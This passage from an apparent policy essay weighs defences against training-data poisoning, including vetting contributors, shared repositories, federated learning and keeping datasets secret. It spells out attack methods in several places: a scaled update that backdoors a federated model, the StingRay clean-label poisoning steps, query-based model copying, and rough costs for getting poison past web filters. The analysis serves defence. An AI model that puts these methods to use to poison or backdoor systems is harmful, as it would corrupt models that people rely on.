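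NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* is a broader successor, backed by agencies from eight countries, now including Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. It was first published on 16 October 2025, according to the Australian agency, ASD's ACSC (2025). The NSA released it in March 2026, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*.

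The successor to the 2025 joint guidance puts more emphasis on keeping poisoned data out, arguing that prevention is often more effective than detection. It advises organisations to keep outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it, and to require a list of the components of any AI system they buy. It describes the threat less carefully, saying the 2025 guidance confirmed that attackers are already poisoning training data. The 2025 guidance treats poisoning as a real danger but gives no example of an actual attack.

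### What restrictions cost

The most obvious drawback of limiting contributors is the loss of data. Common Crawl supplies 97 per cent of the documents available for Dolma 3, according to Graf and colleagues, and all of those in FineWeb. A developer that accepted no crawled pages would have to train on the little that remained or pay for replacements. In practice, then, developers can close or vet only some of their sources.

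Restricting who can contribute would do the most harm in languages with little text online, because they have fewer publishers to approve. It would also be most useful there, because an attacker can more easily dominate a small body of text. Restrictions could also increase the influence of a government that controls the established news outlets, since those may be the easiest sources to approve. Carlini and colleagues cite a warning that careless filtering tends to remove the experiences of marginalised people.

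Relying on a few suppliers creates what Sherman calls single points of failure, because an attacker who gets into one supplier can reach all its customers. A trusted supplier can also change hands. Lohn describes a volunteer who grew tired of maintaining Event-Stream, free software downloaded two million times a week, and handed it to another volunteer. The new maintainer altered the code to steal Bitcoin.

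Excluding outsiders does not protect training data from malicious insiders. Carlini and colleagues' defences assume that maintainers, curators and the people who run the download tools are all honest. Digital signatures can show which employee changed a file, but not whether the change was malicious.

Restrictions therefore work best against people who have only casual access, such as pranksters, protesters and marketers. An intelligence agency may be able to get around them by recruiting an employee or breaking into a supplier, but recruiting an insider costs more and is more likely to be discovered than posting comments.

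### Keeping shared data but checking it

Lohn's brief proposes keeping shared sources open but stopping developers from trusting them blindly. Machine learning advanced quickly because researchers shared datasets, trained models and code, which saved others from repeating the work. ImageNet, for example, contains more than 14 million images that people labelled by hand, and few developers could afford to build their own version.

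The US defence and intelligence communities would first list the datasets, models and code libraries that critical systems use most. Experts would then examine these and score their security, perhaps under guidelines from NIST. A trusted repository would distribute the versions that passed, along with their hashes. Lohn thinks a list of hashes would be useful even without the repository, because developers could use it to check copies they obtained elsewhere. The brief also recommends public money for basic security work, including efforts to identify trustworthy contributors.

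When experts approve a dataset for a shared repository, one careful examination can serve thousands of users. This suits a fixed dataset like ImageNet better than a web crawl, which changes with every new collection. It is difficult to decide that a version is good, however, and Lohn acknowledges that subtle attacks, such as Shafahi and colleagues' clean-label images, are hard for current systems to detect. Even if the repository guarantees that everyone receives the same file, that file may already have been poisoned when the experts approved it.

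A trusted repository would also be an attractive target. Lohn recounts how intruders changed the code of Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, and customers kept installing the altered product for years. The same could happen with a dataset, although a public log of hashes would make later changes easier to spot.

Lohn also advises against cutting rival countries off from American sharing platforms. After US sanctions forced the code-hosting site GitHub to restrict access in some countries, China began to develop its own alternatives. If developers elsewhere relied on those, attackers would have another place to tamper with shared data.

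### Federated learning as a test case

Federated learning restricts the movement of data but not who may contribute. The NSA and its partners recommend it for privacy, but the server can't check the records behind an update. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined total of the updates, so the server can't examine individual updates either.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed how one participant can exploit this. In each round the server sends the current model G to a random group of participants. Participant i trains it further to get a local model Lᵢ, and the server computes

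new model = G + (η/n) × the sum of all the changes (Lᵢ − G),

where n is the total number of participants and η controls how far the model moves in a round. An attacker who trains a model X with a backdoor can't simply submit it, because averaging would cancel most of the change. Instead the attacker submits

G + (n/η)(X − G).

The server multiplies the attacker's change by η/n, which undoes the enlargement. When the model is nearly trained, the honest participants' changes mostly cancel out, so the new model is close to X.

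The researchers tested this on two tasks. In the first, 100 participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and the attacker wanted it to classify cars with a particular feature, such as green paint, as birds. The second used posts by 83,293 Reddit users, each treated as a participant, to train a model that predicts the next word. The attacker wanted it to complete certain sentences with a chosen word, such as a brand name. In both tasks, the attacker doesn't need to alter anything after training, because ordinary users supply the trigger.

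One attacker, selected for a single round, immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100 per cent without reducing accuracy on the main task. The rate then declined gradually, but even a fairly weak word backdoor remained effective for more than 20 rounds. An attacker who only poisoned their own data and followed the normal training procedure failed to plant a backdoor in one round.

With repeated attacks, controlling 1 per cent of participants in the image task worked as well as poisoning the data of 20 per cent. In the word task, eight participants were enough for an average success rate of 50 per cent. The server picked 100 participants per round, so eight attackers would expect to be picked only about once in the 100 rounds tested. Data poisoning needed far more participants for a similar effect. (The paper gives 400 in one place and 2.5 per cent, or about 2,100, in another.)

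Most of the danger in these tests came from the attackers' control over their updates, which NIST would class as model poisoning. If the server could verify that every participant had run the approved training program, an attacker would be limited to poisoning data, a much weaker method. Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted that the systems of the time did not check this.

The usual reply is robust averaging, in which the server uses the median of the updates, for example, instead of their average. An enlarged update then has little more influence than an ordinary one. But this has several limits:

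- Honest participants differ. Someone who types in a rare language sends an unusual update, and a median tends to ignore it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues cite evidence that medians greatly reduce the accuracy of complex models when participants have different kinds of data.
- Attackers can make their updates look normal. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this by adding a penalty for suspicious updates to the attacker's training objective. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes later attacks that keep the size and spread of an update within the range a defence allows.
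- Some methods can backfire. Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, made the attack stronger. If it selects the attacker's update, no honest ones remain to dilute it.
- The server needs to see individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

The server can instead cap each participant's influence and add random noise, a form of differential privacy. This partly reduced the attack's effect but also made the model less accurate at its main task.

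*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) treats this replacement attack as less realistic than one in which several participants send poisoned updates over many rounds. A lone attacker's backdoor may fade, but fading gives limited protection if the model keeps learning for as long as it is used, because the server may select the attacker again.

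Vetting contributors is more practical when they are a few institutions than when they are millions of individuals. A company that trains a keyboard model on millions of phones can't investigate every owner, and malware could take over an honest owner's phone. Ten hospitals training a model together can check one another's security, sign contracts and agree to audits. They need these precautions because each hospital supplies about a tenth of the updates, and taking the median of ten updates gives little protection if intruders get into several hospitals.

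## Limiting who can see training data

A developer can vet everyone who contributes to a dataset and still publish it. Reading a dataset doesn't let an attacker change it, but it can make other attacks easier.

An attacker who can read the data can choose where poison will do the most damage, as Carlini and colleagues did when they searched LAION-400M's captions for useful entries on domains that were for sale. An attacker could also look for subjects with few examples, which take less poison to corrupt. Someone who compares a released dataset with the web crawl it came from can see which pages the developer discarded and write text that resembles the pages the developer kept. Anyone with the data can also train a copy of the model and use it to prepare evasion attacks.

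### Advice in the Belfer Center report

Comiter's Belfer Center report recommends that everyone who builds an AI system review how they collect, store and share data, and set out the results in a written policy. For critical systems, "data should by default not be shared". Exceptions need good reasons, and staff may not make them informally. Comiter argues that attacks are much easier for someone who knows the dataset, and that wide sharing makes it more likely that someone will steal the data or accidentally copy it to an insecure computer.

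The advice on collecting data is mainly about poisoning and errors. Organisations should ask five questions about every dataset:

- How could an adversary have manipulated what the data describe?
- Does an adversary know that someone is collecting the data?
- How did the organisation prepare the data, and could anyone have stolen or corrupted them in the process?
- What errors might the data contain?
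- What is missing or underrepresented?

Depending on the answers, the organisation should remove suspect examples, prepare the data again, discard it or collect more. The second question is about also keeping the data collection itself secret, since an adversary who knows about it may interfere.

Comiter notes that organisations protect passwords far more carefully than datasets. They should encrypt data in storage and in transit, and keep it secret at every stage, from collection through labelling and training to archiving. They should also hide the model's settings and watch for intruders. A map of which systems share which data would let them see at once which systems a leak had put at risk. Encryption tied to particular users would make it easier to trace anyone who passed data on.

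These rules would be compulsory for most government systems, for companies that sell AI to the government, and for high-risk private uses such as self-driving cars. They would be optional elsewhere. Comiter acknowledges that the rules conflicted with US policy at the time. A federal research plan called for agencies to share data openly, and the Department of Defense relied on shared datasets because military data are expensive to collect.

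The advice to keep training data secret is mainly meant to stop attackers from using the data to build a copy of the model, which would help them find inputs that fool the original. But Comiter notes that attackers without the dataset can still assemble a similar one, send queries to the finished model, or try altered inputs at random. How much secrecy helps therefore depends on how much less effective these methods are than having the dataset.

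### Poisoning with partial knowledge

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of limiting an attacker in four separate ways. Their FAIL framework covers the attacker's knowledge of the features a model uses, its learning algorithm and its training examples (instances), as well as the attacker's power to change features (leverage).

They tested a clean-label attack called StingRay. Suppose the attacker wants an Android malware detector to accept a particular malicious app:

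1. The attacker finds harmless apps that resemble the malicious one.
2. The attacker adds a few of the malicious app's features, such as the permissions it requests, to copies of the harmless apps. The copies still do no harm, so their label is correct.
3. The attacker trains a substitute detector on data that include the copies and checks whether it now accepts the malicious app.
4. If not, the attacker adds more copies, up to 0.5 per cent of the training set. Once the attack works on the substitute, the attacker releases the copies for the real developer to collect.

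Suciu and colleagues also used StingRay on an image classifier and, for comparison, tried an evasion attack on a classifier of handwritten digits. The table shows the percentage of attacks that worked on the real model. Ranges cover the results for two or three versions of the same limit.

| What the attacker lacks | Poisoning, images | Poisoning, malware | Evasion, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 50 | 80 |
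| Some of the features | 63–71 | 3–12 | 3–7 |
| The exact algorithm or network design | 65–67 | 33–35 | 10–20 |
| Some of the training examples | 68 | 27 | 18 |
| Some or all of the training examples, with similar ones in their place | 62–69 | 21–29 | 18–19 |
| The power to change some features | 70–78 | 32 | 4–80 |

Hiding training examples from the attacker had little effect on the poisoning of the image classifier, but it roughly halved the success rate of attacks on the malware detector. An attacker who had none of the real training apps succeeded 21 per cent of the time with 8,514 similar apps and 29 per cent of the time with 43,865.

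Even a 25 per cent success rate is useful to a criminal with several malicious apps. If four attacks are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68,

compared with 0.94 when each attack has a 50 per cent chance.

One result supports the idea that attackers benefit from knowing which examples to imitate. In the image test, the attacker with more substitute pictures did slightly worse, at 62 per cent against 69. Suciu and colleagues suggest that poisoning works better when the developer's training set also contains the originals of the altered pictures, and that this attacker more often altered pictures whose originals were not in the set. They do not establish which examples would be worth keeping secret.

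Hiding features protected the malware detector much better than hiding examples. An attacker who knew only a fifth of the features succeeded 3 per cent of the time, despite expecting 79 per cent from their own tests. This false confidence helps the defender, because the attacker may not discover the mistake until the developer retrains the model, which may be months later. Security companies often keep some features secret for this reason. Hiding features can also require hiding the training data, because some features, such as rare words, come from the data and anyone who has it can work them out.

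Limits on what attackers can change may matter more than limits on what they know. Suciu and colleagues attacked a system that uses Twitter posts and official databases to predict which software flaws criminals will exploit. The attacker could post tweets but not edit the databases, and even with full knowledge of the system, succeeded only 6 per cent of the time.

The evasion column probably overstates the value of hiding training examples. The attacker with full knowledge appears to have had the trained model, since the attacks worked equally often on the attacker's model and the real one. The fall from 80 to 18 per cent may therefore be partly due to the attacker no longer having the model's exact weights, which a released dataset would not provide.

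### Substitute data and copied models

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, looked at why an attack prepared on one model works on another. Suppose an attacker wants to adjust a poisoned example so that it does as much damage as possible. Let g be the direction in which a small change to the example raises the real model's error fastest, with its length ‖g‖ giving the rate. The attacker can calculate only the corresponding direction for a substitute model, which differs from g by an angle θ. Moving the example a small distance ε in that direction raises the real model's loss by about

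ε‖g‖ cos θ.

With full knowledge, θ is zero and the attack has its full effect. A substitute model still achieves 87 per cent of that effect when θ is 30 degrees, and half when θ is 60 degrees. The attacker therefore needs a model that responds to changes in much the same way as the target, and may not need the same data to build one.

The researchers tested this on classifiers of handwritten 8s and 9s with 500 training images, adding up to 125 poisoned ones to reduce overall accuracy. For some pairs of substitute and real model, poison prepared on the substitute did more damage than poison prepared with full knowledge of the real model. This can happen because the search for the most harmful example can get stuck on a poor solution, and a smoother substitute sometimes leads to a better one. The best substitutes generally matched the real model's complexity, meaning how closely its settings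 let it fit individual examples. This gives some support to Comiter's advice to hide those settings, although Demontis and colleagues note that attackers may be able to estimate them.

The experiment used very small datasets and generated the poison with simple classifiers. Neural networks often resisted the poison, as did random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The results are therefore better evidence about simple classifiers than about large modern networks.

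To test evasion attacks, Demontis and colleagues trained the real classifiers on 5,900 images and the attacker's substitutes on 5,900 different ones. When the substitutes were simple models, an attacker with about 1,200 similar images could do nearly as well as one with all 5,900, without seeing any of the real training data or querying the real model.

An attacker who can send queries needs even less data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, copied a classifier of handwritten digits on a commercial service called MetaMind. They had uploaded 50,000 training images themselves, but then attacked the finished classifier as outsiders who could see only its answers:

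1. Collect a small set of images and ask the service to label them.
2. Train a copy on these images and labels.
3. For each image, calculate which small change would most affect the copy's answer. Add the changed image to the set and ask the service to label it.
4. Train the copy again on the larger set, and repeat. Each round doubles the number of images.
5. Alter new images until they fool the copy, then send them to the service.

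The researchers tried two starting sets. One contained 150 images from the same collection as the training data but not in the training set. The other contained 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the first copy was 81 per cent accurate and the second 67 per cent. But altered images made using the first copy fooled the service 84 per cent of the time, and those made using the second fooled it 79 per cent of the time. Access to images from the original collection therefore raised the success rate by at most about five percentage points, and part of that may come from starting with 50 more images.

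The method also worked on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96 and 89 per cent of the altered images. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) applies it to several more kinds of classifier. The paper reports that copies based on neural networks or logistic regression, a simple statistical technique, could substitute for all of them except decision trees.

These success rates are far higher than the 18 or 19 per cent that Suciu and colleagues found without the full training set. They attribute the gap to how earlier researchers chose their extra training images, which brought the copy closer to the original. Papernot and colleagues also counted any wrong answer as a success, while Suciu's attacker wanted a particular one. Suciu's evasion method stops changing an image as soon as it fools the copy, but Demontis and colleagues explain that attacks transfer better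 when they continue until the copy is highly confident in the wrong answer.

A developer who wants to prevent copying should therefore limit and monitor queries as well as protect the data. Comiter recommends such monitoring but admits that it is hard. A customer who sends the same image a hundred times may be an attacker or may just be testing new software.

### Attacks that secrecy barely affects

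An attacker needs hardly any knowledge of the other training data to plant a backdoor in a language model. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attacker had no access to the clean data, the model's design or the training recipe, yet the finished agent still had the backdoor. The attackers in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and in Chen and colleagues' face recognition test knew similarly little.

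StingRay's poisoned examples have to outweigh the clean examples that resemble its target, so knowing those clean examples helps the attacker. A backdoor teaches the model to respond to something that rarely or never appears in the clean data, so there is little to outweigh. The attacker can search the public web to choose an unusual trigger. A planted false claim has to compete with accurate text on the subject, but the attacker can usually find most of that text online.

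A released dataset could help outside attackers get poison past the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues point out that open projects such as Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb reveal their exact sources and filtering tools. They add that nobody has measured how much this helps an attacker.

Their own figures give a rough idea of the most that an attacker could gain by knowing which pages will pass. About 6,300 comments on pages that accept them would put 250 into the training set, because the filters discard roughly 94.5 per cent of the pages. If the attacker could choose only pages that will pass, the number would fall to

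250/0.719 ≈ 350,

where 0.719 is the share of comments that survive text extraction. That is an eighteenth of the work. The real gain would be smaller, because pages change between crawls. An attacker could also get much of it without seeing the finished dataset, by running the public filters on pages from Common Crawl. This may even work against a developer who publishes nothing, if that developer's filters resemble the public ones.

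Secrecy would most clearly stop poisoning through expired domains, since an attacker who can't see a dataset's list of URLs doesn't know which domains to buy. Published hashes also stop this attack for users who check them, without hiding the list. Secrecy is more useful for a specialised system, such as a malware detector, whose training data outsiders can't easily reproduce. It also makes evasion harder if similar data are scarce and the developer limits queries. It does little against backdoors, planted claims or floods of junk.

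### Arguments for open datasets

Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography, is that a system should remain secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. By the same reasoning, a developer should assume that the training dataset will leak. A stolen dataset is much harder to replace than a stolen password, because the developer would have to collect new data and retrain the model.

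Defenders of secrecy can reply that it is only one layer of protection. Comiter recommends it alongside checks on collection, intrusion detection and plans for responding to attacks. The experiments support this for specialised classifiers, since halving an attacker's success rate is worthwhile even if it is not a complete defence. However, a developer who relies on secrecy may neglect the other layers. Testing the system against an attacker with full knowledge would help prevent this, although Demontis's results show that even such a test can underestimate the damage.

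Openness also lets outsiders look for problems, as Carlini and colleagues did when they investigated expired domains. Such searches can miss a small attack, but openness becomes more useful over time because anyone can run new detection methods on old public datasets. Only the owner can do this with a secret dataset.

Much of the research on defences also depends on open data. Hu and colleagues added their poison to FineWeb, and Graf and colleagues could test whether comments survive filtering because the developers of Dolma 3 had published their filters. Lohn's policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) favours continued sharing and proposes competitions, with purpose-made datasets, to find better ways of detecting tampering.

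Secrecy also makes it harder to hold developers to account. Comiter gives the example of an AI system that helps courts decide on bail. Many methods of checking whether such a system is fair rely on published data and models, but publishing them also helps attackers. The people affected by the system have a strong claim to know what data it was trained on, and withholding that information improves security only if someone could realistically use it to attack the system.

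A developer can hide which web pages it chose and how often it used them, but it can't make the text itself secret, because anyone can download Common Crawl. Comiter suggests treating a system as easy to attack if a similar dataset is easy to assemble. By that test, secrecy does little to protect the pretraining data of a typical language model. It does more to protect fine-tuning data that the developer commissioned, though an attacker who works as a contractor will still see some of it.

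### Between publication and secrecy

A developer could release a dataset only to researchers who apply and prove their identity. This would keep out casual attackers while allowing some outside research. But every approved user holds another copy that someone could steal, and a determined attacker could apply under a false identity or through a real university. Encryption tied to each user, as Comiter suggests, could help trace a leak but not undo it. Applications also take time. A developer could reject its critics, so an independent body would be a better judge of who should get access.

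Developers could also publish the data after a delay, for example when they withdraw the model. Nobody could then use the data to prepare evasion attacks while that model was in service. The delay is less useful if the next model learns from much of the same data. Old data can also help an attacker to poison new data. Carlini and colleagues studied earlier snapshots of Wikipedia to predict when the next snapshot would copy an article. Publishing the earlier snapshots a few months late would not have prevented this, as long as the schedule stayed the same. A delay also postpones the discovery of any poison until after the model has done harm.

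For systems that must be both fair and secure, Comiter suggests letting a trusted third party audit them instead of publishing everything. An auditor could examine the whole dataset, including parts that copyright or privacy law prevents the developer from releasing. But reading a random sample would be very unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If a billion documents include 250 poisoned ones, an auditor who reads 100,000 has about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one. The auditor would do better to check where the data came from and run detection programs on all of it. The public would still have to trust the auditor's competence and independence.

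Developers can make such an audit easier to trust by publishing a single hash for the whole dataset before training, using the tree of hashes described in the previous section. The auditor can then confirm that the developer has not changed the data since. The hash reveals almost nothing about the contents, but it does not prove that the developer trained the model on that dataset and nothing else.

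A developer could also keep the dataset private but let outsiders search it for phrases. Someone who had extracted a likely trigger from a model could then check whether it appeared in the training data, and how often. But an attacker could use the same service to check whether planted text had passed the filters. The developer could reduce this risk by limiting searches to approved investigators, or to the training data of models already in use.

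A developer can restrict access to only part of a dataset. A company that trains a malware detector could publish its public samples, keep its customers' files and its secret features private, and let an auditor see everything. A language model developer could publish its list of web pages with hashes, since hiding the list gives little protection, and restrict access to its fine-tuning data.
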